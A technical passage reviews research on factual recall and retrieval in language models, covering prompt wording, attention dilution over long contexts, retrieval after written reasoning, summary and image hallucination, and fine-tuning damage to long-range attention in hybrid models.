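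Recall depended most on the last few words of the request. Changing the colon in the list request to "is" raised the first copy's recall from zero to 94.8%. Across sixteen requests, average recall rose from 2% to 97% as the number of final tokens matching the training sentence increased from one to four.

Larger models gave similar results, but the gap was not always as wide. When the first stage contained only statements, Llama-3.2-1B recalled 4.8% of the facts from the list request and Qwen2.5-1.5B recalled 60.3%. Qwen had probably learned to handle such requests in its original training. With five forms, both models recalled 99.7%.

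### Swapping the vector before the answer

The requests "The capital of X is" and "The capital of X:" are identical up to the end of the country's name. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the vectors at the name are also identical, including any facts the model has added to them. Yet the first copy recalled 99.5% of the capitals from one request and 2.4% from the other. The difference must arise at the final position, which is "is" in one request and a colon in the other.

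Jang and colleagues tested the role of this position by swapping its vector, or hidden state, between two requests. They ran the model on "The capital of X is", saved the vector at the final position in an early layer, and used it to replace the vector at the colon in the list request. Recall rose from 0.000 to 0.963. The reverse swap lowered the statement form's recall from 0.997 to 0.023. Recall did not recover when they used a random vector of the same size or swapped the vector at the country's name instead.

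At the input to the fifth of the model's 24 layers, even a saved vector from a request about a different country restored recall to 0.951, and one from a request for a currency restored it to 0.946. The vector therefore put the final position into a state from which the model could retrieve the capital, rather than supplying the capital itself.

Much of that state is the identity of the last word. Before the first layer, swapping the vectors is the same as replacing the colon with "is". Even a vector from "The weather today is" restored recall to 0.734 at the fifth layer. Two layers later, it restored recall to only 0.018, while vectors from requests about other countries still restored it to at least 0.70. By then, the vector also had to reflect that the request was about a country.

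The swap locates the fault at the final position, but Jang and colleagues did not measure attention, so it is unclear whether routing or extraction failed. The vector at this position determines the position's queries in later layers, so the wrong vector could have directed attention away from the name. But the same vector also enters the feed-forward layers and contributes directly to the output. Recording the attention from this position to the name, or transferring only the attention weights from a successful run, would help to distinguish a routing failure from an extraction failure.

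The researchers also placed the same unrelated 30-token passage before each request. The first copy's recall stayed at 0.000 for the list request and was 1.000 for the statement form, so the failure did not depend on the request being at the start of the input. But 30 tokens are too few to test the effect of length. With a score margin of 8, the dilution formula predicts that adding 30 positions to a text of 10 lowers the weight on the evidence only from 0.997 to 0.987.

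Changing the vector at the final position during training also affected later recall. In another experiment, the model again learned the new facts as statements, but the researchers shifted the vector before each capital towards those produced by other request forms. When they tested the model without any shift, recall from "The capital of X:" was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% after ordinary training and 10.0% after random shifts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, random shifts alone raised recall from 48.2% to 72.2%, and targeted shifts raised it to 99.3%, so some of the benefit may come from varying the vector in any direction.

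### Missing facts and failed recall in large models

Small models trained on invented facts can show that failed recall is possible, but not how common it is in the models people use. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The newest models tested, GPT-5.2 and the Gemini 3 family, have since been replaced.

To check whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the article's text up to the answer, typically about 100 words. The model had to complete the sentence or answer a question placed at the end. They counted the fact as stored if the model answered correctly more than half the time on either task. To check recall, they asked four questions without the passage. Two followed the article's order, such as where Oasis first played, and two reversed it, such as which band first played at that club. The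 model had to be right more than half the time on all four.

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts by this measure. They failed to recall 26–34% of the facts without written reasoning and 11–12% with it. Recall failures made up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's remaining errors, and missing facts made up the rest.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring rules, which require a model to pass only one of the two storage tasks but all four recall questions. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each item independently, it would pass at least one storage task 99% of the time but all four recall questions only 66% of the time. It would then seem unable to recall about a third of what it had stored, even though every item was equally hard. Results for the same fact are not independent, so the real distortion is smaller. The passages may also help a model guess, although the researchers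 tried to exclude guessable answers.

The more specific comparisons are better evidence of a recall problem. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited articles and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts in the first group and 63.3% in the second. Requiring four correct answers accounts for some of this gap, but the gap is large.

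Recall also depended on the direction of the question. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when questions followed the article's order and 74% when they reversed it. When the models could choose from several answers, reversed questions were no harder. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models know the link in both directions and fail only to recall it. But the choices include the name the model would otherwise have to recall, so knowing the link in one direction could be enough. Asked which band first played at a certain club, a model could recall where each listed band first played and pick the one that matches.

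Written reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could not recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts that the models did not seem to have stored. It also made correct answers more consistent across repeated attempts, so lucky guesses can't explain most of the gain. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps the models find facts they already have. Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest, and it reduced GPT-5's gap between the two directions from about nine points to two, possibly because it lets a model write down candidate answers and check each one in the easier direction.

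Unlike Jang and colleagues, Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in any of 104 comparisons. The two results are compatible because the studies tested different changes in wording. Calderon and colleagues compared ordinary questions that followed the article's wording with more natural versions, in models trained on vast numbers of questions. Jang and colleagues used request forms that their models had not learned to connect with the facts. Calderon and colleagues studied only the models' answers, so their results do not show whether attention caused the failures.

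### When the weights and the context disagree

A model can also fail to retrieve a fact in its weights because the context supplies a different answer. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. The models gave the true, memorized answer more often for countries that were common in their training data.

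The researchers then looked for heads that favoured one answer over the other. In Pythia-1.4B, they found a "memory head" that promoted the memorized capital and an "in-context head" that promoted the one stated in the context. They multiplied the memory head's values by −0.7, which reversed and slightly weakened its contribution. Across about 63,000 prompts, the share of answers that followed the context rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share of memorized answers fell from 43% to 4%.

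Pushing the model toward memorized answers was harder, and strengthening the memory head raised their share only to 50%. The feed-forward layers supply much of the stored knowledge, so one head may not be able to add what they leave out. Because the intervention changed the head's values and not its attention weights, it shows that the head's output can determine the answer, but not that attention had gone to the wrong place.

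The head mostly promoted words related to geography. The same change did not work on a broader set of facts about products, people and other subjects, where the model gave fewer answers from either source and more that matched neither.

*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that the roles are not fixed, because the same component can contribute to both kinds of answer. According to Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, that study also found that heads can switch roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict. The effect of changing several heads together was not always the sum of their separate effects. This makes it risky to label a head using one set of prompts and then rely on that label to control answers to another set. The 2025 study proposes a method that runs the model twice to reduce the problem, and reports improvements across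 11 datasets and six model designs.

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the capitals test on 31 models and found that the wording of the question could reverse the result. Given the same false statement, Qwen3-14B never gave the memorized capital in a question-and-answer format, but gave it 95.0% of the time when the request began "Of course, the capital of".

Such a change may not be a retrieval failure, because the prompt doesn't specify whether the model should accept the false statement, and "of course" suggests that the speaker wants the commonly known answer. The result still shows that testing a single wording isn't enough to tell whether a model generally answers from its weights or from the context.

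### Longer contexts and reliance on the weights

Dilution could make a model answer from its weights instead of the context as a text grows. Suppose a statement in the context adds 6 times its attention weight to the logit of its answer, while the model's weights add a constant 3 to the logit of another answer. In the earlier example with a margin of 8, the statement's attention weight was 0.75 among 1,000 positions and 0.23 among 10,000. Its contribution would fall from 4.5 to 1.4, and the model would switch to the answer from its weights.

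Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Unseen*, found that as the context grew, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B more often gave the answer stored in their weights even when a passage in the context gave a different one. The trend was clearer in Llama. For each model, they collected 300 questions that it answered consistently from its weights. They then supplied a passage with either the same answer or a different one, and added irrelevant text to lengthen the context.

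The researchers looked only at the answers, so dilution is just one possible explanation. Some of their passages did not contradict what the model knew. In one example, the model knew of a table tennis player called Wang Nan, while the passage described a speed skater with the same name. The question asked only for Wang Nan's occupation, so both answers could be correct.

Fouilhé and colleagues placed 128 tokens of text about plant cells between the false statement and the question, and the effect varied by model. The share of answers that followed the context fell by 28.2 points in Qwen3-4B and by 38.8 points in one Ministral model. In Pythia-2.8B it rose from 29% to 93%, which dilution can't explain. When the same text came before the false statement, Pythia-2.8B followed the context only 40.7% of the time, so the position of the added text mattered as well as its length.

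Improving retrieval from the context can also make recall from the weights worse. Fu and colleagues found that STRING, the change to position encoding described in the previous section, helped models when the answer was in the context. When the context was irrelevant, or related but unhelpful, STRING made them more likely to take a wrong answer from the text instead of giving the right one from their weights.

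Some questions require a model to combine a fact in its weights with one in its context. Fu and colleagues built a needle test that asks for the favourite thing of the person who wrote a certain book. The model has to recall the author from its weights, then find the statement about that author in a long text that also gives other people's favourite things. The table compares this test with an ordinary needle test.

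| Model | Ordinary test, three other statements | Two-source test, no other statements | Two-source test, three other statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.8 | 96.7 | 74.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Not reported | 95.8 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9 | 90.7 | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Not reported | 94.2 | 98.9 |

Without other statements, a model could answer by finding the only favourite thing in the text, without recalling the author. The last column therefore better tests whether a model can combine the two sources. The larger Llama model did no better on it than the smaller one, while the larger Qwen model did much better. These comparisons are tentative because some models answered as few as two different questions, repeated with many text lengths and needle positions.

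Fu and colleagues chose books whose authors Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B could name consistently when asked directly. The two models' errors therefore probably came from failing to recall the author within a long text, failing to find the matching statement, or both.

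## Retrieval after the model has written a long continuation

In a long continuation, such as the month-by-month forecast described earlier, each token the model writes puts the starting balance one position further back and takes a little of the attention weight. Some of the new figures also resemble a starting balance.

The model's own text can also help, because it can repeat the evidence. Suppose the balance has a score margin of 8 in a text of 10,000 positions, and so a weight of 0.23. If the model has restated the balance correctly and the restatement gets the same score, their combined weight is 0.37. If the restatement is wrong but gets the same score, the right and wrong figures each have a weight of 0.19.

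### How the prompt fades

In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) measured how much of a prompt remains in a model's internal vectors as the text after it grows. Xiang gave small Pythia and Qwen models two different prompts, each followed by the same passage, so any difference between the vectors had to come from the prompts. Beyond the first layers, this difference shrank roughly as t^(−0.55) to t^(−0.7), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. At that rate, 72% to 80% of the difference present at 100 tokens is gone by 1,000.

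Dilution seems to cause at least part of this. Early in training, raising the prompt's attention scores enough to cancel the dilution stopped the decline. Xiang also proved that, under certain conditions, the difference must eventually shrink almost as fast as 1/t, but the proof is not useful for trained models at the lengths in the experiment.

People wrote the passages, and nothing in them required information from the prompt. Even if a fact leaves only a faint trace in the average vector, the model can still retrieve it when a later question produces a well-matched query.

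### Looking up a value after solving a problem

In *RecaLLM*, Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) directly tested retrieval after reasoning. They gave five models with seven to eight billion weights a long dictionary that paired keys such as 2880 with random ten-character strings. In one version of the task, the prompt included the key; in the other, it included a maths problem whose answer was the key, so the model had to solve the problem before looking up the value.

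They also tested whether the models were losing track of the key. In cases where a model had solved the problem, they stopped it as it began the lookup, restated the key, and supplied the start of the entry exactly as it appeared in the dictionary, so the model only had to copy the rest. The table shows the percentage of correct values. Short contexts had 4,000 to 32,000 tokens and long ones 64,000 to 128,000.

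| Model | Direct, short | After reasoning, short | Start supplied, short | Direct, long | After reasoning, long | Start supplied, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 27.1 | 40.7 | 25.5 | 2.2 | 7.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 61.1 | 32.0 | 32.8 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| ProLong-8B | 79.5 | 7.7 | 22.2 | 30.3 | 0.0 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 | 33.0 | 37.7 | 33.8 | 11.9 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 82.2 | 47.6 | 53.2 | 43.2 | 8.8 | 16.2 |
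| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 72.9 | 53.4 | 52.5 | 37.0 | 14.9 | 17.9 |

Every model was worse at retrieval after reasoning, although its accuracy on the maths stayed high. Giving the models the start of the entry recovered only part of the loss. In one example with 4,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B wrote the same wrong string with or without that start.

Whitecross and Rahimi call the effect "lost in thought" and conclude that the models mostly identified what to retrieve but could not copy it faithfully. The fault could still lie in either routing or extraction, because a head must attend to the right entry before it can copy a random string, and the study did not measure attention. They hypothesize that related tokens written during the reasoning act as distractors. The Qwen3-8B example fits this hypothesis, since the model had listed more than 250 keys before giving the wrong value.

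Dilution can't explain much of the loss. In short contexts with thinking off, Qwen3-8B wrote only 236 more tokens than in direct retrieval, yet its accuracy fell by 35 points. At a margin of 8, adding 236 tokens to a text of 4,000 lowers the attention weight on the evidence from 0.43 to 0.41. R1-Distill, a version of Llama trained further on written reasoning, wrote about 2,000 fewer tokens than in direct retrieval and still lost almost half its accuracy.

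The comparison has other weaknesses. Some models often did not attempt the lookup. R1-Distill tried it in only 41% of the short-context cases in which it had solved the problem. The direct version also had an advantage unrelated to reasoning, because its prompt sometimes stated the key before the dictionary and the model could compare each entry with the key as it read. In the maths version, the model learned the key only after reading the whole dictionary, and restating the key at that point does not restore the advantage. Comparing only the cases in which the key came after the dictionary would show how much the order matters.

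### Copying by exact match

To fix this, Whitecross and Rahimi propose having the model quote earlier text when it needs information from that text. The model writes a special marker, a word-for-word quotation and a closing marker. Inside the quotation, software blocks every token that would not continue an exact match with the prompt or the model's own earlier writing.

In the passport example, once the model has written "passport is in the" inside the markers, the only word it can add is "drawer". In the dictionary, only one value can follow each key, unless the model has already written a wrong one next to that key. An exact text search therefore does much of the retrieval that attention would normally do, so a correct answer does not show that attention has improved. The restriction also can't ensure that the quotation is relevant.

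The models learned to quote evidence by training on about 1,600 annotated examples, followed by reinforcement learning on 20,000 tasks of at most 10,000 tokens each. The training rewarded them for both quoting the right evidence and answering correctly. On a separate set of problems that required reasoning before retrieval, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 23.0% to 97.6% in short contexts and from 7.5% to 86.3% in long ones.

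Most of this gain came from the training, which included 2,000 tasks of the same kind. Averaged over all lengths, accuracy was 92.8% with the full method and 72.1% with the same training but no restriction on what the model could write inside the markers. The restriction seemed to lower scores when exact wording mattered less. On questions that required combining facts from several documents, the model scored 62.2 with the restriction and 70.2 without it.

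The benefit extended to other tests and to texts much longer than those in training. On RULER at 128,000 tokens, the Qwen model's score rose from 66.8 to 82.9. A Llama model trained the same way quoted less often at 96,000 tokens and above, and its accuracy on the dictionary tasks also fell.

### Copying the model's own mistakes

When a model writes a wrong value, it adds a statement to its context that conflicts with the correct one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn, the model had to look up the number for a given word and add it to a running total. The researchers edited earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong.

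The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. The scoring checked only whether each new total followed from the previous one, so an old mistake did not automatically make later answers wrong. Even when the record contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, which suggests that length has a separate effect. Larger models were no less affected by their own errors, but models that reasoned in writing before each answer were not affected.

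Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B a series of 400 records, one per message. For each record, the model had to write a running count and report whether its code had appeared before. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps, probably because it only had to add one to the number in its previous answer.

Serval then raised one count in the model's history by 10. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When each later message also stated the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. The model therefore relied on a nearby number, whether or not it was correct.

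Recognising old codes was harder. The error rate rose from 0.0019 per step in the first half of the series to 0.011 in the second. Many of the extra errors came from longer gaps, which occurred only late in the series. The model did not get worse at recognising codes that had appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, missing 7 of 120 repeats in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. It missed 20 of 80 repeats when the gap was 150 steps and 8 of 80 when it was 300, so distance alone does not explain the misses.

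False alarms also rose, from 1 among 3,860 new codes to 39 among 3,740. This fits the interference from accumulating items described earlier, but the text also grew longer, and the experiment could not separate the two effects.

### The end of a long summary

A summary has to draw on its source throughout, so it can show whether the source loses influence as the model writes. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The summaries were up to 2,000 words long. They split each summary into individual claims and used another model to score how well the source supported each one, from 0 to 1.

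The table shows scores for each fifth of the long summaries of Wikipedia articles, averaged over the eight source lengths.

| Model | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o mini also declined towards the end, so Mistral was the exception. In short summaries, the decline was about the same for sources of 1,000 and 8,000 tokens. It was larger in long summaries, so how much the model had written seems to have mattered more than the length of the source.

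Yang and colleagues tested whether any summary would lose support toward the end, because the less important material that comes last may be harder to state accurately. They used news articles that had summaries by human writers. Support for the human summaries dipped in the middle and recovered, while support for Llama's summaries fell below 0.6 at the end.

Yang and colleagues also found that Llama gave the last sentence of its summary nearly four times as much attention as the first or middle sentence, while Mistral gave all three similar amounts. They take this as a sign that attention shifts from the source to the model's own text, which makes unsupported claims more likely. But the detailed comparison covers only two models, which differ in many other ways, and the researchers did not test whether shifting attention back to the source would make the claims better supported.

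The best of four remedies was to summarise the source in sections and then merge the results. For sources of 7,000 tokens, this raised Llama's score for the last fifth from 0.64 to 0.75. The model reads and writes less at each step, so the improvement does not show whether the long input or the long output caused the decline. AdaCAD, which adjusts the model's word choices to favour the context over the weights, left that score at 0.64.

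### Biographies from memory

Long answers also become less accurate when the facts come from the model's weights, but apparently for a different reason. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote biographies of 183 people. When the requested length rose from 100 to 500 words, the share of correct claims fell from 94.5% to 90.5%.

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations. The first was that early errors lead to later ones. They put a mistake in the opening sentence, such as a wrong birth date, and had the model continue. Accuracy in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and accuracy over everything after the opening rose slightly.

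The second explanation was the length of the preceding text. In this test, the model wrote about a person's early life at various lengths, then 200 words about the person's career. The career section was 92.5% correct after about 100 words on early life and 92.3% after about 400. When the first section covered personal life instead, accuracy was 92.5% after about 150 words and 92.8% after about 450.

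The third explanation, called facts exhaustion, fitted best. A model starts with the facts it knows well and has to use less certain ones as it continues. If so, an answer split between two topics should contain fewer errors than one of the same length about a single topic. Accuracy on early life and personal life was 85.4% when each answer gave 200 words to each topic and 82.5% when it gave 400 words to one.

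These results are compatible with the summary study. A summary depends on a source text that gets further away as the model writes, while a biography depends on facts stored in the weights. Recall of those facts begins at the subject's name, which a biography keeps repeating, so attention may not have to reach far back. The biography results also cover only a few hundred words of preceding text, too few to rule out an effect after 2,000. If the model uses the clearest points first, running out of them may contribute to the decline in summaries.

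### Attention to an image

In models that answer questions about pictures, the evidence is an image at the start of the context. In *Remember-R1*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much final-layer attention went to the image while models reasoned in writing. The share fell as the answers grew, and fell less in correct answers than in wrong ones. Dilution alone would cause some decline, because attention is spread over more tokens. Harder questions may also lead to both longer reasoning and more errors.

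The researchers then trained models with three additional rewards. One was for keeping attention on the image as high at the end of the answer as at the start. The others were for mentioning visible details and for attending to the relevant part of the image. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on two tests:

| Training | MathVista | MMVet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 53.0 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 60.2 | 60.0 |
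| All rewards except sustained attention | 62.2 | 63.4 |
| All rewards | 65.5 | 63.4 |

Rewarding sustained attention added 3.3 points on MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning about images, and almost nothing on MMVet, a broader test. Ordinary training on correct answers produced most of the improvement on both. Attention to the image also declined more slowly after the full training, but the training had rewarded sustained attention directly.

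Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) asked in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* whether length itself makes models describe objects that are not in the picture. In three older models, such errors became more common towards the end of a description. The researchers then gave the model less to describe, by cropping the image to about a third of its area or by describing part of it in the prompt and asking for other details. In both cases, the errors appeared earlier in the answer.

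This resembles how models run out of facts when writing biographies, in that the model invents objects once it has described those it can recognise. Attention may still be involved. The models' attention concentrated on the matching part of the image when they named a real object, but was scattered when they named an invented one. The scattering could result from having nothing to attend to rather than cause the error.

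### Counting one record at a time

Written reasoning can also make retrieval much easier. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), models counted short records scattered through essays of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, with 1 to 20 records in each essay. They either answered at once or reasoned first, usually by listing the records. In the shortest texts, the median accuracy of immediate answers was 100% with three records, 30% with ten and 0% with twenty. Across all lengths and counts, reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

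The benefit became less reliable in longer texts, as these percentages for five records show:

| Model | Immediate answer, 1,000 tokens | With reasoning, 1,000 tokens | Immediate answer, 20,000 tokens | With reasoning, 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36.7 | 100 | 33.3 | 43.3 |
| Nemotron-3-4B | 46.7 | 96.7 | 13.3 | 73.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 73.3 | 96.7 | 16.7 | 70.0 |

Shan and colleagues examined how Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B counted records in texts of about 10,000 tokens. When the models answered immediately, a group of attention heads at the final position attended to most of the records at once. Disabling 32 of these heads in Qwen3-8B changed its answer by an average of 54.5% of the true count, compared with 4.0% for random heads from the same layers. The models used this broad lookup, but it gave them only a rough estimate of the total.

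When the models reasoned, certain heads attended mainly to the next record just before the model listed it. Disabling these heads raised the rate at which Qwen3-8B failed to list the next record by 60 percentage points, while disabling random heads raised it by 10. In Gemma-4-E4B, the increases were 80 and 7 points. Writing the list therefore splits one broad lookup into a series of lookups with one target each.

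The models also tracked their position in the list. When the researchers replaced the internal vectors at one listed record with those from the next, Qwen3-8B skipped a record and continued from the later point in 24 of 30 trials. It never did so when they put a record's own vectors back.

Once the list was complete, the models could answer without the original text. Erasing the vectors at the original records left Qwen3-8B's accuracy at 97%, while erasing those in the list reduced it to 1%. But errors in the lookups that produce the list compound, as they do in a chain of flip-flop reads. If each lookup independently has a 5% chance of failing, a list of 20 records is complete only 36% of the time.

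### When writing helps

In the counting task, the model lists the evidence as it writes, so the final answer depends on a short list nearby. In the dictionary task, the model's reasoning produces the key, but the model still has to find the value in the original text. This difference fits the earlier finding that Mistral did much better on school mathematics when it worked from its own recitation of the facts.

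This does not fully explain why the counting models could keep finding records after they had begun to write. Similar entries in the original text may also matter. The counting records stood out from the essays around them, while the dictionary contained hundreds of entries in the same format, so a slightly weaker match could lead the model to the wrong one. The dictionary task also required the models to copy a random string exactly. Hiding the counting records among near-identical ones, or asking for a single distinctive record after a maths problem, would help to separate these explanations.

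On any task, bringing a fact forward helps only if the model copies it correctly, as the altered count in Serval's experiment shows. Earlier reasoning can also hurt performance once the model no longer needs it. *Free()* (2026) adds a module to a model that periodically deletes redundant steps from its reasoning. On tasks that needed more than 80,000 tokens of reasoning, the standard Qwen3-235B got nothing right, while the version with deletion got about 50% right. Deleting text reduces dilution, removes distractors and shortens distances, so the gain could come from any of these effects. Deletion may also help by preventing the reasoning from breaking down altogether, which the paper reports is common in very long attempts.

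## How later training damages long-range routing

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further so that it follows instructions or reasons better. This fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce errors on new examples. If none of those examples requires a fact from 100,000 tokens earlier, nothing in the training protects the model's ability to find such a fact.

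### Models with only a few softmax layers

Most of the evidence comes from hybrid models. Their softmax layers store a key and a value for every token, so the storage they need grows with the length of the text. The other layers, called recurrent layers here, carry a fixed-size memory forward, as an LSTM does. At each token, they fade the memory slightly and add the new key and value. All earlier tokens share the same space, so individual facts become hard to recover from a long text.

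In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen3 models into hybrids called HypeNet. They replaced one softmax layer at a time with a recurrent one and measured the harm. They then kept softmax attention in the quarter of layers where replacement most damaged recall from a text, relative to common-sense reasoning. The table compares the result with a version that has no softmax layers.

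| Version of Qwen3-1.7B | Common-sense tests | Needle test, 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 38.6 |
| Softmax in a quarter of layers | 55.9 | 94.9 | 94.1 | 79.9 |
| No softmax layers | 56.0 | 64.1 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Losing the last softmax layers made no difference to common-sense reasoning but nearly eliminated retrieval from long texts. The hybrid did better than the original at 128,000 tokens partly because its softmax layers use no position encoding. Adding one (RoPE) to these layers lowered the hybrid's score at that length to 19.7.

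Other hybrids depend on softmax attention just as heavily. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, switched it off in three of them, and needle-in-a-haystack accuracy fell to zero even though no text exceeded 4,096 tokens. One of the three, Jamba, needed only 5 of the 32 heads in each softmax layer for near-perfect retrieval. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025), disabling nine heads in the hybrid Zamba2-7B lowered its MMLU accuracy from 64.3% to 34.9%, while its score on other knowledge tests stayed at 70%. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) describes a hybrid that keeps 20 of the original model's 512 attention heads. Damage to a few heads can therefore remove most of a hybrid's ability to retrieve.

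### After training on worked solutions

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, fine-tuned four hybrid models on mathematics problems with written reasoning. The training lasted only 100 steps and used texts of up to 16,384 tokens. They ran three needle tests on each model before and after training. All four models still scored at least 98% on the easiest test afterward. The table shows accuracy on the other two at 256,000 tokens, including the effect of a repair described below.

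| Model | Test 2, before | After | Repaired | Test 3, before | After | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet-Nemotron-2B | 22.2 | 11.6 | 7.6 | 40.6 | 27.8 | 34.0 |
| HypeNet-2B | 56.2 | 41.8 | 40.8 | 23.4 | 10.6 | 30.2 |
| HypeNet-5B | 93.4 | 83.6 | 85.4 | 75.2 | 65.4 | 76.4 |
| HypeNet-9B | 67.2 | 9.4 | 19.6 | 52.0 | 22.8 | 42.6 |

The training did improve reasoning. HypeNet-9B's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 15.3% to 62.3%.

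The damage depended on text length. On test 2, fine-tuning raised HypeNet-9B's accuracy from 64.2% to 89.0% at 32,000 tokens but lowered it from 95.8% to 64.2% at 64,000. The longest test texts were 16 times longer than any text used to convert or fine-tune the HypeNet models, so retrieval at that length may have been fragile even before fine-tuning.

The damage also depended on the training data. Fine-tuning on Tulu-3, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, raised HypeNet-9B's accuracy on test 2 at 256,000 tokens from 67.2% to 78.4%. A second set of reasoning traces lowered that accuracy to 22.4%, although it improved the model's programming. But the same traces raised HypeNet-5B's accuracy on test 3 from 75.2% to 91.4%, so training on written reasoning does not always harm retrieval.

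### Does the training signal fade with distance?

Zhou and colleagues trace the loss to the way training changes attention scores. When a query attends to position s, the signal that training sends to their score is

signal = aₛ × G · (vₛ − v̄)

Here aₛ is the attention weight on position s, vₛ is the value at that position, v̄ is the head's output (the weighted average of all the values), and G measures how changes in that output affect the model's error. A position that receives almost no attention therefore gets almost no training signal.

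They then treat a reasoning trace as a chain of hidden steps. Each step depends only on the one before it, and each token depends only on the current step. In such a chain, the statistical link between two positions weakens by some factor ρ with each token between them. They conclude that the average size of the signal at a distance of τ tokens is at most

C × ρ^τ

where C is a constant. With ρ = 0.99, this limit falls to 37% of C at 100 tokens and to 0.004% at 1,000.

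A head uses the same matrices to compute queries and keys at every distance, so changes that help with nearby pairs also alter distant matches. A weak training signal from distant pairs would not cause this damage by itself, but if there is almost no signal, training does little to correct the damage.

However, the proof does not establish the limit. It bounds the average signal and uses this as a bound on the average size, but positive and negative signals cancel in the average. For example, signals of +1 and −1 have an average of zero but an average size of 1. The proof also assumes that the model is already close to optimal, which would make the average signal zero at every distance.

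The argument therefore rests on measurements. In HypeNet-2B, the size of the signal closely followed an exponential decline with distance. The researchers also found that the typical distance between repeated tokens was about 172 tokens in reasoning traces and 115 in ordinary prose, because mathematical working keeps reusing the same symbols. They argue that damage occurs when the signal fades over a shorter distance than this, since the text then requires attention over distances that training no longer reinforces. They acknowledge that the same decay should occur with any training text, so it can't alone explain why training on ordinary instructions did no harm.

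Weakening matches equally at all distances could also do the most harm in long texts. In the dilution formula, lowering the evidence's margin from 13 to 11 reduces its weight from 0.93 to 0.65 among 32,000 positions, but from 0.63 to 0.19 among 256,000. Recorded attention provides some evidence of a shift towards nearby text. In the most affected layer of HypeNet-5B, 25 of the 32 heads attended to closer positions on average after fine-tuning.

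### Putting back the old queries and keys

If fine-tuning damages routing, restoring the old routing should help. QK-Restore tries this by replacing the matrices that produce queries and keys in the softmax attention layers with those from a copy of the model saved before fine-tuning. It leaves the rest of the fine-tuned model unchanged and needs no further training.

On test 3, the repair raised HypeNet-5B's accuracy at 256,000 tokens from 65.4% to 76.4%, slightly above the original 75.2%. The model's accuracy on harder mathematics problems fell only from 49.3% to 48.7%. In HypeNet-9B, the repair recovered 18% of the loss on test 2 at 256,000 tokens, about half at 128,000 and all of it at 64,000.

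Zhou and colleagues also restored other combinations of matrices in HypeNet-2B. These are the results at 128,000 tokens:

| Matrices restored | Test 2 | Test 3 | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 | 7.6 | 34.4 |
| Queries and keys | 83.2 | 30.8 | 33.7 |
| Queries only | 79.0 | 24.4 | 34.2 |
| Keys only | 71.6 | 13.2 | 34.2 |
| Values only | 36.6 | 15.2 | 32.1 |
| Model before fine-tuning | 88.0 | 30.4 | 4.7 |

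Restoring the values is a control because it also undoes part of the training. It made results on test 2 worse, so the benefit of restoring the old queries and keys does not come just from moving the model back towards its earlier state. On test 3, however, restoring the values helped slightly more than restoring the keys.

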